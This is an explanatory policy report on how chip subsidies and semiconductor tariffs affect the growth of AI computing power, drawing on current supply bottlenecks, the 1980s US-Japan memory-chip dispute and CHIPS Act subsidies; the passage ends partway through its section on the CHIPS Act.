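# Do chip subsidies and semiconductor tariffs speed or slow the growth of AI computing power?

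## How AI computing power is made, and where subsidies and tariffs act

Subsidies and tariffs are two of the oldest measures governments use to influence where companies make computer chips and what buyers pay for them. A subsidy is public money for a company that builds a factory at home, and a tariff is a tax on imports. Both now affect artificial intelligence because developers train and run AI models on specialized chips that only a few companies can make.

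An accelerator is a chip built for AI calculations, such as an Nvidia graphics processing unit (GPU) or a Google tensor processing unit (TPU). AI compute is the computing power of these chips. A fab is a factory that makes chips on wafers, which are thin discs of silicon. A subsidy for a fab might add to the world's supply of accelerators or only move part of that supply to another country. A tariff might reduce the number of accelerators that data centers install or only reduce the seller's profit. The outcome depends on which input is scarce when the policy takes effect and on who sets the price.

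American policy matters most because most of the chips go to the United States. According to *AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up there and about 10% in China.

### From wafer to data center

Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei all design their own AI accelerators, but Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) notes that nearly all of the world's supply passes through one manufacturer, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). US export controls have cut Huawei off from TSMC, so it relies on a separate supply chain. TSMC prints the processors on wafers using its newest manufacturing processes, which the industry labels 5, 4, 3 and now 2 nanometers. Chips made with these processes are called leading-edge chips. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that draw the finest patterns.

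The finished wafer yields logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. These dies are of little use without fast memory. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make nearly all high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, which is made of stacked memory chips. They ship the stacks to TSMC, which joins them to the logic dies in a step called advanced packaging. TSMC's version, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), places dies and memory side by side on a thin silicon layer full of tiny wires. Mistakes at this stage are expensive because the working dies and memory in a failed package are lost too.

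These steps take months even when every factory is running. Epoch AI estimates that the logic dies are made roughly 16 weeks before an accelerator ships and packaged roughly 8 weeks before. Server makers then mount the accelerators on boards and build them into racks with ordinary processors, networking gear and power supplies. The racks go into a data center, where each accelerator draws about 1,000 watts at full load. Ten million accelerators would need 10 gigawatts for the chips alone, and they would stay in storage until that power was available.

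Subsidies act near the start of this chain. A grant or tax credit lowers the cost of building a fab, memory plant or packaging plant, and the first chips follow years later. Tariffs act near the end, when goods that have already been made are imported, so their effect depends on the form in which a component crosses the border. Most HBM goes first to TSMC's packaging plants, so a US tariff on memory chips imported separately would miss most of it, while a tariff on finished accelerators or servers would cover the memory, processor and packaging together. The current US tariff on advanced chips exempts imports for American data centers.

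### How fast the supply is growing

*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Epoch AI, October 2026) estimates from chip sales that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and with Nvidia's H100 chip newly on the market, it grew roughly sixfold a year. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports a record debut for the new generation in the following quarter, which lends some support to this explanation.

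The 2.5-fold figure is for new chips per quarter. The installed total grows at nearly the same pace, with a 2.6-fold rise in one year according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

The growth comes partly from making more chips and partly from making better ones. The same group estimates that Broadcom shipped some 800,000 Google TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the second, with twice the total computing power. AI compute can more than double in a year, even though TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage, because designers put more computing power on each chip and take wafers that would otherwise have gone into phones. TSMC had no comparable packaging capacity to divert, so it had to build more. Epoch AI puts CoWoS capacity at 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. In *TSMC CoWoS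 output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, a report for the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES, Chen (2026) cites market talk of at least 200,000 for 2027.

### The binding constraint

An accelerator needs all its inputs at once, so the scarcest one sets the number that companies can build and switch on. That input is the binding constraint. Suppose that in a given year the world has

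- wafers for 10 million accelerators,
- packaging for 8 million,
- memory for 7 million,
- power for 12 million.

Output is 7 million accelerators, limited by the supply of memory. A new fab that raised the wafer supply to enough for 11 million would not increase output. New memory plants would increase it to 8 million, at which point packaging becomes the limit and any further memory sits unused. To reach 10 million, companies would have to expand both memory and packaging.

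Losses work the same way. If a trade dispute took away wafers for 2 million accelerators, output would stay at 7 million, but if it took away memory for 2 million, output would fall to 5 million.

The real supply chain is a little more flexible than this arithmetic implies. Designers can change how much memory they put on a chip, companies hold inventories, and one buyer can outbid another. Outbidding matters most for wafers. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest American designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. A designer short of wafers could therefore pay more and take some from a phone maker, while a designer short of HBM could only take it from another AI chip designer.

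The main constraint also changes over time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) dates the packaging bottleneck to late 2024 and early 2025, after which TSMC's new lines eased it and memory became the tightest component. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, covers the whole buildout rather than the chip alone. It names electric power as the most common constraint in 2024 and 2025 and chip production as the constraint in 2026. The two accounts are compatible, because a cloud company can lack the power to run its racks in the same month that a chip designer is waiting for memory. Power shortages also affect chip supply, because a company that expects to run out of power orders fewer chips, which gives chipmakers less reason to expand.

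A fab takes two to four years to build, and sometimes longer, according to CNAS. If a government subsidizes production of whatever is scarce today, something else may be scarce by the time the factory is finished.

By late 2026, nearly every part of the chip itself was in short supply. Epoch AI expected the memory shortage to last through 2027, with all three HBM makers effectively sold out. CNAS found that TSMC's 3-nanometer lines had been running near or above their planned capacity since late 2025 and that its 2-nanometer capacity was booked through 2028. In May, CNAS cited an industry assessment of packaging as "tight but easing", though a packaging shortage had reportedly led analysts to cut their forecast of Google's 2026 TPU output from four million to three million. Four months later, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen 2026) still listed packaging and both leading-edge processes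 as in short supply.

Smaller parts have also become bottlenecks. EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity*, from December 4, lists optical components and printed circuit boards, and a shortage of either can delay a finished product even when the silicon is ready. In November, NVIDIA announced agreements with Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics to support more production of substrates, the base layers on which packaged chips sit.

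For now, power seems to limit the growth of AI computing less than chip supply does. 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"*, covered TSMC's October earnings call for the Korean outlet iNews24. TSMC, which has its own reasons to fear building too much, said it had sent a team to inspect power supply and data center construction in the United States. It said demand still exceeded supply after accounting for both and for its customers' finances. It expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, whereas in April its chief executive had still pointed to 2027 as the year when supply could meet demand. A chipmaker's claims about demand for its own chips deserve some skepticism, but TSMC is also investing $60–64 billion in new capacity and equipment this year based on that expected demand.

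No published source clearly ranks memory, wafers and packaging by how much each limits AI chip production in late 2026. Memory is most likely the binding constraint, with leading-edge wafers a close second, so a policy that increased the supply of only one would soon be limited by the other.

### Additional and relocated capacity

A policy can create additional capacity, which would not exist anywhere in the world without it, or relocated capacity, which the company would have built anyway in another country. Only additional capacity increases world supply, so a new factory at home is weak evidence that world supply has grown. TSMC plans 13 plants for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan over the next few years and another five or six elsewhere, according to *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, a report by 郑 (2026) for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. If a foreign grant persuaded TSMC to build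 12 in Taiwan and one more abroad, the capacity would be relocated and the number of accelerators would stay the same. If the grant led it to build all 13 and one more abroad, the extra plant would be additional.

Some subsidized capacity is only partly additional. A grant may bring a plant forward by two years, so that its capacity is additional only for those two years. Or a plant may be additional for its owner but not for the world. TSMC describes the supply of chipmaking equipment as still tight. If ASML can deliver only a limited number of machines in a year, a subsidized fab that takes ten of them leaves ten fewer for everyone else, and some of the capacity gained in one country is lost in another.

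Subsidies could add capacity because chipmakers are cautious about building fabs. Fabs cost billions of dollars, take years to finish and have often opened during a slump. CNAS found that TSMC and the large memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, just as spending on AI took off, and it attributes part of the 2026 shortage to those cuts. Public money that covers some of the loss from a slump could persuade a cautious company to build more.

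But customers have begun to offer the same insurance. Epoch AI describes reports of large buyers offering to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, and even for the lithography machines to go in them. Shilov reports that Nvidia's commitments to suppliers and customers had reached $540 billion by November 2026. With so much private money available, it takes stronger evidence to show that a subsidy to a leading-edge plant added capacity that would not have been built otherwise. Less evidence was needed in 2023, when memory makers were losing money.

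### What an accelerator costs and who pays when the cost rises

The most detailed public estimate covers Nvidia's B200, a chip from 2024. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* breaks down the production cost as follows. The last line is the total minus the other lines.

| Part of a B200 | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | $2,900 |
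| Advanced packaging | $1,100 |
| Dies and memory lost in failed packages | about $1,000 |
| Logic dies | $900 |
| Power delivery, circuit board, assembly and testing | about $500 |

These are modeled numbers. Epoch AI assumes that memory costs $14–17 per gigabyte and a processed wafer about $17,000, and it estimates packaging losses at $420 to $1,700. The estimate leaves out research, software, networking and everything else Nvidia pays for beyond the module.

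Memory makes up an even larger share of component spending across all the accelerators of the four big American designers. Epoch AI estimates that share at 63% in the last quarter of 2025, up from 52% at the start of 2024, compared with 15% for packaging, 13% for logic and about 10% for the rest. Memory's share could be as low as 54% or as high as 73% if every cost were at the end of its range that lowers or raises that share the most.

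The selling price is several times the production cost. The Business Engineer, a business newsletter and a weaker source than the cost estimates, gives a price of $30,000 to $40,000 for a B200 and a margin of roughly 82%. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026) puts Nvidia's reported company-wide margin a little lower, at 74.8%, as one would expect from an average that includes boards and complete systems.

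With a margin that wide, changes in the cost of making a chip are small relative to its price. If a fab in a more expensive country charged 20% more for its wafers, the logic in a B200 would cost $180 more, about half a percent of a $35,000 price. TSMC has reportedly considered raising packaging prices by 20% (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*), which would add $220 on the B200 estimate. A tariff on the finished accelerator would add much more because it applies to the value of the import, not the cost of its silicon. A 10% tariff on a $35,000 accelerator would be $3,500, more than the cost of all its memory.

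Pass-through is the share of a tariff or other added cost that buyers pay through higher prices. In a competitive market, it depends on how strongly supply and demand respond to price. If a 1% price increase raises supply by a% and reduces demand by b%, buyers bear a/(a + b) of a small tax. When makers can expand freely at a steady cost, a is very large and buyers pay nearly all of the tax, because no maker will keep supplying chips below cost. When output is fixed, a is zero and the seller bears the whole tax, because the price is already the most buyers will pay for the available chips. Similarly, makers keep a per-chip subsidy while output cannot grow, but it reaches buyers as lower prices once output can grow.

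That result for fixed output holds only if the tax falls on every buyer. An American tariff does not, so sellers can send chips to untaxed customers abroad. Suppose 72% of a fixed supply goes to the United States, and buyers everywhere respond equally to price changes. A 10% tariff would then raise the American price by about 2.8% and lower the price elsewhere by about 7.2%. Some chips would move abroad, but world supply would not change.

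A seller with a high margin can absorb a tariff more easily than a seller with a low one. If Nvidia bore the whole $3,500 tariff on a $35,000 B200, its margin would fall from 82% to 72%. A server assembler with a 5% margin would lose money on every unit if it absorbed a tariff equal to the same share of its price, so it would have to raise prices or stop selling. It is less clear whether Nvidia would choose to absorb the cost. In the textbook case, a single seller that faces a straight-line demand curve and can make more chips at a constant unit cost earns the most by passing half of the tariff on to buyers.

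The present shortage may increase the share of a tariff that sellers pass on to buyers, contrary to the simple theory, because some prices seem to be below what buyers would pay. TSMC has reportedly turned down requests for capacity from Nvidia and Broadcom, and CNAS says it reserves production lines for long-standing customers such as Apple, even at lower prices. A seller with more orders than it can fill can add a tariff to its price and still sell every chip. Rental prices suggest how much room there is for increases. CNAS found that an hour on an H100, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2022, cost more in spring 2026 than it had several years earlier. The production cost of those chips had already been spent, so scarcity alone explains the rise.

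Large buyers have been paying more. Epoch AI's *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs* notes that Microsoft's capital spending plan of $190 billion for fiscal 2026 includes about $25 billion for higher component prices. Shilov adds that rising costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing strategy for fiscal 2028, which suggests that it does not intend to absorb them all itself. Because these are responses to a shortage rather than a tax, they show that buyers can pay more, but not what share of a tariff they would pay.

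Epoch AI finds that accelerator performance per dollar has grown by an average of 49% a year. At that rate, a 10% price rise undoes about three months of improvement. The cost of a whole data center would rise by a smaller percentage because, as Epoch AI points out, chip prices exclude the considerable cost of servers, clusters and buildings.

### One-time losses and slower growth

A 10% loss sounds large in most industries. In one that grows 2.5-fold a year it is soon made up, and the delay equivalent, the time growing supply needs to make up a one-time loss, puts a number on this. Let supply grow g-fold each year, and let a policy cut it by a fraction x, after which it grows as fast as before. Supply regains the level it would have had at time t after a further d years, where

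(1 − x) · g^(t + d) = g^t

and therefore

d = ln(1/(1 − x)) / ln(g).

For a 10% loss at 2.5-fold growth, this is 0.105 / 0.916 = 0.115 years, or about 1.4 months. The second column of results shows how much this depends on the growth rate.

| One-time loss of supply | Delay at 2.5-fold growth | Delay at 1.5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 months | 0.3 months |
| 5% | 0.7 months | 1.5 months |
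| 10% | 1.4 months | 3.1 months |
| 20% | 2.9 months | 6.6 months |
| 50% | 9.1 months | 20.5 months |

The same formula applies to gains with the sign reversed, so a policy that added 5% to supply would bring every later level of computing power forward by a little over half a month. x has to be the change in working accelerators. If memory is the binding constraint, x may be zero even after a 10% loss of wafers.

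The calculation assumes that the growth rate does not change, but even a small drop in that rate can soon reduce supply by more than a large one-time loss. If growth slipped from 2.5-fold to 2.4-fold a year, supply would be 4% below its old path after one year and 18% below after five. The shortfall would exceed the 10% loss after about two and a half years and would keep growing.

A lasting tariff could have that effect if it reduced the profits chipmakers use to pay for new plants, or if the threat of changing rates made them wait. The dip in investment in 2023 and 2024 shows the risk, because it led to a shortage two years later. Buyers may also be less able to absorb higher prices than their size suggests. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter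 of 2026. Companies that have to borrow for the next data center may respond to higher prices by ordering fewer chips, and TSMC and the memory makers watch for weaker orders when they decide how much to build.

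## Memory chips and laptop screens, 1986 to 1996

Between 1986 and 1991 the United States twice raised the price of imported computer parts, once for memory chips and once for laptop screens, to protect American companies that made the same kinds of parts. Both policies ended long ago, so researchers can follow prices, profits and factory locations from start to finish.

### The dumping complaints

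The chips were dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), a computer's working memory and the same basic technology that companies now stack to make HBM. Each generation was named for the number of bits a chip held, so a 64K chip stored about 64,000 bits and its successor, the 256K, stored four times as many. According to Irwin (1996), in *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry*, the American share of the world DRAM market fell from 70% in 1978 to 20% in 1986, while the Japanese share rose from under 30% to 75%. Japanese firms had kept investing through slumps, spending about 28% of sales on plant and equipment between 1978 and 1985, compared with 16% for American firms.

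*The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Trade Conflict* (Irwin, 1996) reports that American shipments of microcomputers grew fivefold from 1981 to 1984 but shrank by 8% in 1985, and that the memory-chip market contracted by 60%. Once a fab exists, one more chip costs little to make, so companies kept producing as demand fell, and prices collapsed. The trade outlet Tech Monitor reported that American memory makers lost $2 billion in 1985–86 and their Japanese competitors lost $4 billion. Of the American firms that sold DRAM on the open market, only Texas Instruments and Micron stayed in the business.

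In trade law, dumping means selling a product abroad for less than it sells for at home or costs to make. The US Commerce Department estimates the shortfall, called the dumping margin, and the International Trade Commission decides whether the imports have injured American producers. If both agencies find against the exporter, importers pay a duty equal to the margin.

Micron, then a small company in Idaho, filed a complaint about Japanese 64K chips in June 1985. Intel, AMD and National Semiconductor filed one in September about EPROMs, a type of memory that keeps its contents without power. In December the Commerce Department opened a case on chips of 256K and above without a company complaint. It put the average dumping margin for 64K chips at about 21%. Its provisional figures were an average of about 40% for the larger chips and a range of 22% to 188% for EPROMs.

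These margins are weak evidence of unfair pricing. The department compared American prices with its own estimates of what the chips should have cost, including a profit of at least 8%. Irwin notes that the one Japanese firm with verifiable profit data on 64K chips had earned more than 8% in the first half of 1985. Japan's share of American 64K consumption fell from 29% in 1983 to under 14% in 1985, which is evidence against the idea that imports caused the slump.

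### How a price floor became an output cut

The two governments settled the cases on July 30, 1986, shortly before the duties would have become final. Under the US-Japan Semiconductor Agreement, Japanese exporters reported their costs to the Commerce Department, which used them to set minimum American prices every quarter. Each company had its own minimum so that efficient producers could still charge less than inefficient ones. Japan also agreed to monitor prices in other countries, and a secret side letter recorded the American industry's expectation that foreign firms would win slightly more than 20% of the Japanese chip market within five years.

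The department based the first price floors on old production data, and by late September the American price of a 256K chip had almost doubled. Prices fell when the floors were lowered the next quarter, but for a while chips were much cheaper in Asia than in the United States. Stories spread of traders flying chips to Canada or Mexico and driving them over the border. A car trunk held about 25,000 chips, so a price difference of $2 per chip made a full load worth $50,000 more in the United States.

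American chipmakers wanted the price floor to apply worldwide, because a floor only in the United States would let Japanese firms undercut them everywhere else. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) had to raise export prices worldwide, and the only practical way was to have companies make and export less. MITI issued production forecasts as guidance, delayed export licenses for companies that ignored it, and in February 1987 recommended a 10% cut in output. Many companies still resisted, but most of them complied after President Reagan imposed 100% tariffs in April on $300 million of Japanese goods, including laptop and desktop computers.

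The change from a price floor to an output cut made the agreement much more powerful. A price floor has no effect once the market price rises above it, but cutting output still raises the price.

### What memory cost, and who gained

A 256K chip sold for about $2.20 at the end of 1986 and $3.50 at the end of 1988, a rise of 59%. A megabyte of memory took 32 of these chips, so its cost rose from about $70 to $112. Memory chips normally get cheaper as they age. For example, the price of a 64K chip fell from $5.42 in 1982 to $3.16 in 1984, according to price data in *Market Access and International Competition* (Baldwin and Krugman, 1986).

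Irwin attributes the spike mainly to a surge in demand for computers, together with the production cuts, which by 1988 had also held back investment in new capacity. In *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, Irwin and Klenow (1994) used company shipments and market prices to estimate the agreement's part. They found that from the third quarter of 1987 it had about the same effect as a 25% increase in Japanese producers' costs for 64K and 256K chips, but only about a 6% increase for the newer 1M chip.

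If Japanese firms had passed on a 25% cost increase in full, the price of the 256K chip would have risen by $0.55, from $2.20 to $2.75. That is a little over 40% of the rise buyers saw. The policy's share of the whole effect was probably smaller, because the price would have fallen without the boom in demand.

EPROMs were subject to the same kind of price floor as DRAMs, but their price did not spike. American companies had never left the EPROM market and Japanese firms had a much smaller share of it, so a Japanese cutback could not raise the price much. DRAM buyers had few alternatives to Japanese suppliers. American DRAM prices stayed well above the official floors after 1989, even though MITI was intervening less, and Irwin cites evidence that the production controls had helped Japanese companies learn to restrict output together.

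Japanese exporters gained the most. Market analysts put their 1988 profits on 1M chips alone at $1.2 billion. Texas Instruments reportedly earned up to 60% of its profits that year from DRAM, and Micron's sales grew sixfold between 1986 and 1988. Irwin reports a rough calculation in which foreign producers gained $835 million and American producers gained $260 million, while American buyers lost $1.2 billion, or about $4.60 for every dollar that American producers gained.

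Computer makers were the main losers. Chips had grown from 6% of the value of the American computer industry's output in 1982 to 15% in 1986, so memory prices mattered more to them. Their Japanese rivals did not share the burden because, as Baldwin (1994) points out in *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement*, the price floor did not apply to sales inside Japan, and prices under long-term contracts there hardly moved. Soon after the first floors were set, American electronics companies warned that they might have to build computers abroad. A rough estimate from 1988 suggests that the agreement eliminated one job in computer manufacturing for each job it saved in DRAM.

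The agreement did little to bring memory production back to American companies, and none of those that had left DRAM returned. In 1989 seven companies, including IBM, backed a joint venture called U.S. Memories, but it collapsed in January 1990 because too few computer makers would invest or commit to buying its chips. To avoid the price floors, Japanese firms opened production lines in the United States, and Motorola bought unpackaged chips from Toshiba, assembled them in Malaysia and imported them under its own name.

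Most of the new competition came from South Korea. The agreement did not bind Samsung, Goldstar or Hyundai, and high world prices made the market more profitable to enter and gave them more money to expand. By the mid-1990s Samsung had overtaken Toshiba as the largest DRAM maker. High prices sped up the Korean firms' entry, so some of their capacity might not have been built otherwise, but it came only after Japanese cutbacks had reduced supply. Micron filed a dumping complaint against the Korean firms in 1992. The Commerce Department first put Samsung's dumping margin at 87.4%, using data from the complaint, and cut it to 0.74% after seeing the company's own costs.

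IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Tandem organized the computer makers' opposition in 1989, more than two years after the first price floors. The 1991 renewal of the agreement, which ran for five years, dropped the floors but kept the 20% target for foreign sales in Japan.

### The duties on laptop screens

In the summer of 1991, shortly after the price floors ended, the United States put antidumping duties on flat-panel displays from Japan at the request of a group of small American display makers. The rate was 62.67% for active-matrix liquid-crystal displays, the sharp, fast screens that were starting to appear in better laptops, and 7.02% for electroluminescent displays, a less common type. The American producers mostly served military and other specialized customers, and none could supply active-matrix screens in volume to a large laptop maker.

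The duty applied to screens imported separately but not to those inside finished laptops. A company that assembled laptops in the United States therefore paid 62.67% on the screen, while one that installed the same screen abroad paid only the ordinary computer tariff, about 4% of the whole laptop's value. In response, Apple, Compaq and IBM moved assembly of these laptops abroad or planned to.

The incentive is easy to calculate. Let a part cost p and face a tariff t, and let the finished machine have an import value m and face a tariff f. Assembling abroad saves money whenever

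t · p > f · m + e,

where e is any extra cost of building the machine abroad and shipping it. Take a laptop worth $2,500 with a $1,000 screen (round numbers chosen for illustration). Assembly at home would incur a duty of $627, and assembly abroad a tariff of $100. The company would save $527 a machine by leaving, minus e. If assembly itself added only $300 of value, no plausible gain in efficiency at the American plant could make up the difference. The tariff on finished laptops would have had to be about 25% to remove the incentive.

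The April 1987 tariffs, by contrast, taxed finished Japanese laptops at 100%, which gave Japanese companies a reason to ship parts and assemble the laptops in the United States.

The screen duty did not last long. The Commerce Department revoked it for active-matrix displays in 1993, after Optical Imaging Systems, the American producer with the most direct stake in it, asked for its removal. Laptop makers had other reasons to build abroad, so it is uncertain how much assembly left because of the duty alone. But the duty did little for the American screen industry it was meant to protect, because buyers could avoid it by importing finished laptops with foreign screens. The wider US tariff now under discussion could create the same problem for accelerators if it covers chips but not the servers that contain them.

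### Learning by doing

The memory dispute also led economists to study an argument for supporting chipmakers that does not depend on unfair trade. When a factory starts making a new chip, as much as 90% of its output may be defective. As engineers find the causes, the failure rate can eventually drop below 10%. The cost of each working chip falls as the company gains experience, which is called learning by doing. A subsidy or a protected home market that lets a company produce more today could therefore lower its costs later.

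Baldwin and Krugman tested this idea on the 16K chip, the first on which Japan became a large exporter. Their study, which appeared in final form in 1988, simulates competition between 1978 and 1983. In the model, each firm chooses a capacity K at the start and produces K batches of chips per unit of time. The number of working chips per batch rises with the number of batches it has already made, so output at time t is

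x(t) = K^(1+θ) · t^θ.

In the model, a firm with twice the capacity makes about 2.6 times as many working chips (θ = 0.39, based on earlier estimates of learning). Larger firms therefore have lower unit costs, and a secure home market helps a firm become large.

The simulated industry has six identical American firms and three identical Japanese ones. Baldwin and Krugman inferred costs from prices by assuming that every firm broke even. They had to add a hidden barrier equivalent to a 26% tariff to reproduce the small American share of the Japanese market. In a second run they removed the barrier, and in a third each country put a 100% tariff on the other's chips.

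| | Japanese market protected | Free trade | Trade war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average price in the US and the rest of the world | $1.47 | $1.30 | $1.49 |
| Average price in Japan | $1.47 | $1.37 | $2.19 |
| American firms | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Japanese firms | 3 | 0 | 5 |

In this model, no Japanese firm enters the market without protection. Protection creates an export industry but makes chips more expensive for everyone, including Japanese buyers. Free trade would have raised economic welfare (the combined gains of buyers and producers) by about 11% in the United States and 6% in Japan. In the trade war, more firms divide the market, so each gains less experience and costs rise. Buyers in Japan, the smaller market, pay 50% more than before.

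The result depends heavily on how strong the learning is. Baldwin and Krugman assumed learning so strong that ordinary competition in a single market would leave room for only two firms, so they also had to assume that companies competed much less fiercely than standard theory predicts. They call the study preliminary and concede that the effects would be much less striking if yields had improved more with time than with output. The model also leaves out any learning that passes from one firm to another.

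Irwin and Klenow measured that missing part. They used quarterly shipments from 1974 to 1992 for 32 companies and seven generations of DRAM, from 4K to 16M. They had no cost data, so they inferred costs from prices and market shares. On average, a company's costs fell by about 20% each time its experience doubled. Experience included rivals' output, but a company learned about three times as much from making one more chip itself as from a rival making one more. Whether the rival was in the same country made no measurable difference. Japanese companies learned no faster than others.

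An example based on these estimates shows what a subsidy could do. Suppose ten companies have each made 10 million chips, and a rival's chip adds 0.3 times as much to a company's experience as one of its own. Each company then has experience worth 10 + 0.3 × 90 = 37 million chips. If a subsidy leads one company to make 5 million more, its experience rises to 42 million and its unit cost falls by about 4%. Each of the other nine gains experience worth 1.5 million chips, and its unit cost falls by about 1.3%. Together, the nine unsubsidized companies save nearly three times as much as the subsidized one, even if all nine are abroad. Lower costs also lead to more sales and more experience, which reduce costs further.

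That is good for the world's supply of chips but a poor reason for one country to subsidize them. Irwin and Klenow add that companies may have bought some of this knowledge, for example through joint ventures or by hiring a rival's engineers, in which case no subsidy is needed to reward it. They also found that experience with one DRAM generation clearly helped with the next in only two of seven cases. A generation lasted three to five years, so any gain from a subsidy would usually have been short-lived.

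Studies of other chips are more favorable to subsidies on this last point. Gruber (1998), in *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, found that learning carried over widely between generations of EPROMs. Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, used data from 2004 to 2019 to study foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. They estimate a learning rate of about 22% and find that experience passes between technologies within a foundry and across borders. They warn that learning across borders depends on companies choosing to share what they know, and can shrink if firms restrict access to their best technology.

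Learning also weakens the case for the price floors of 1986. A company that expects its costs to fall with experience has good reason to sell its first chips below their current cost, but a test based on current cost treats this as dumping. Baldwin argues that the price floors did more harm to American industry than to Japanese industry because they ignored the learning curve.

A subsidy can lower costs in this way only if it increases production. A company whose fabs are already full gains no added experience from a grant until it opens a new plant. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* finds that yields improve more through deliberate engineering work than through volume, and that some of the knowledge gained is specific to the plant where engineers developed the process. Moving production could therefore lose some of that knowledge, and the new capacity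 may start with higher costs than the capacity it replaces.

### How far the comparison holds for accelerators

DRAM in the 1980s was close to a commodity. An average of 18 companies made each type, and buyers could replace one company's chip with another's. Margins were thin or negative for much of the period, so producers could not absorb higher costs for long. An AI accelerator, by contrast, comes from one of a few designers and usually from one manufacturer, and software written for one design does not run unchanged on another. Nvidia's margins also give it room to absorb a tariff.

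HBM is closer to the older case, because the DRAM market still swings sharply, most recently from glut in 2023 to shortage in 2026. A policy that led the three HBM makers to invest less could raise prices, as the Japanese cutbacks did.

New competitors would also take longer to arrive. South Korean firms could enter DRAM because it was a standard product and they could obtain the technology from abroad. Goldberg and colleagues found no country other than the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. TSMC is the main holder of the technology for leading-edge logic, and it has no reason to share it with a rival. If a trade dispute reduced TSMC's output, no company would be ready to fill the gap as Samsung did in DRAM.

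On the other hand, a price increase matters for less time when chips improve faster. If each doubling of cumulative production cuts costs by 20%, a 25% cost increase like the one Irwin and Klenow estimated cancels exactly one doubling, because 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. At the recent pace of improvement in accelerators, a 25% price increase would set buyers back about seven months.

Chipmakers led the campaign against Japan in the 1980s, but Bown's *How the United States Marched the Semiconductor Industry into Its Trade War* describes them as reluctant participants in the later conflict with China. IBM made more chips than any other company in the mid-1980s but also bought large numbers of them, and it used its influence in the industry association to block a joint dumping complaint. Google and Amazon are in a similar position today because they design accelerators and also pay for the data centers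 that use them.

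## Subsidized factories in the United States, Japan and Germany

The trade measures of the 1980s made foreign chips more expensive. Since 2021, governments have relied more on subsidizing domestic chip factories. The United States, Japan and Germany each promised billions for new plants. TSMC opened its plant in Kumamoto, Japan, on schedule, but Intel's plant in Ohio is at least five years late, and Intel never built the one it planned in Magdeburg, Germany.

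### How to tell additional capacity from relocated capacity

Nobody can observe what a company would have built without public money, so the best evidence is how its worldwide investment plan changed after the award. If the company drops a similar plant elsewhere, the subsidy may only have moved the plant, although a company short of cash or customers might have cancelled it anyway. Even a factory that would not have been built without the subsidy adds no AI accelerators if it makes chips for cars.

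The end of the pre-subsidy period is hard to date. *Employment Impacts of the CHIPS Act* (Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen, 2025) found that American chipmakers began hiring in June 2021, when the Senate passed a forerunner of the subsidy law, 14 months before the law itself. Samsung announced its Texas plant that November, also before the law, but it already had good reason to expect the money.

A simple model shows which projects a subsidy can add. Let a fab cost C, and let V be the profit the company expects from running it, in today's money. Without aid, the company builds if V is at least C. If the government pays a share s of the cost, the subsidy adds a fab only when

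(1 − s) · C ≤ V < C.

A 35% subsidy on a $20 billion fab changes a company's decision only if the company expects the fab to be worth between $13 billion and $20 billion. A company that expects $22 billion would build anyway and receives $7 billion, while one that expects $12 billion still does not build. Raising the subsidy from 25% to 35% adds only the fabs worth between $13 billion and $15 billion, but it costs the government another $2 billion for every fab that qualifies.

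The same money can also change where a company builds a fab. Suppose the fab worth $22 billion would cost $18 billion in Taiwan and $20 billion in the United States. Without aid, the company would earn $4 billion in Taiwan and only $2 billion in the United States. A 35% American subsidy would raise its earnings in the United States to $9 billion. Both sites are profitable, so a company with enough customers, engineers and machines would build at both. If it has enough of them for only one fab, it would build in the United States, and world capacity would be the same as without the subsidy.

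### The CHIPS Act and its tax credit

The United States passed its main subsidy law, the CHIPS and Science Act, in the summer of 2022, after a chip shortage during the pandemic. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026) puts the American share of world chipmaking capacity at around 37% in 1990 and 10% in 2022.

The CHIPS Act set aside $39 billion for factories. By January 2025 the Commerce Department had awarded up to $30.7 billion to 19 companies for 40 projects, plus $5.5 billion in loans. About 59% of the award money was for leading-edge logic and 20% for leading-edge memory, the kinds of chips that accelerators need. The department pays as companies reach agreed milestones, and the last projects should finish in 2033.

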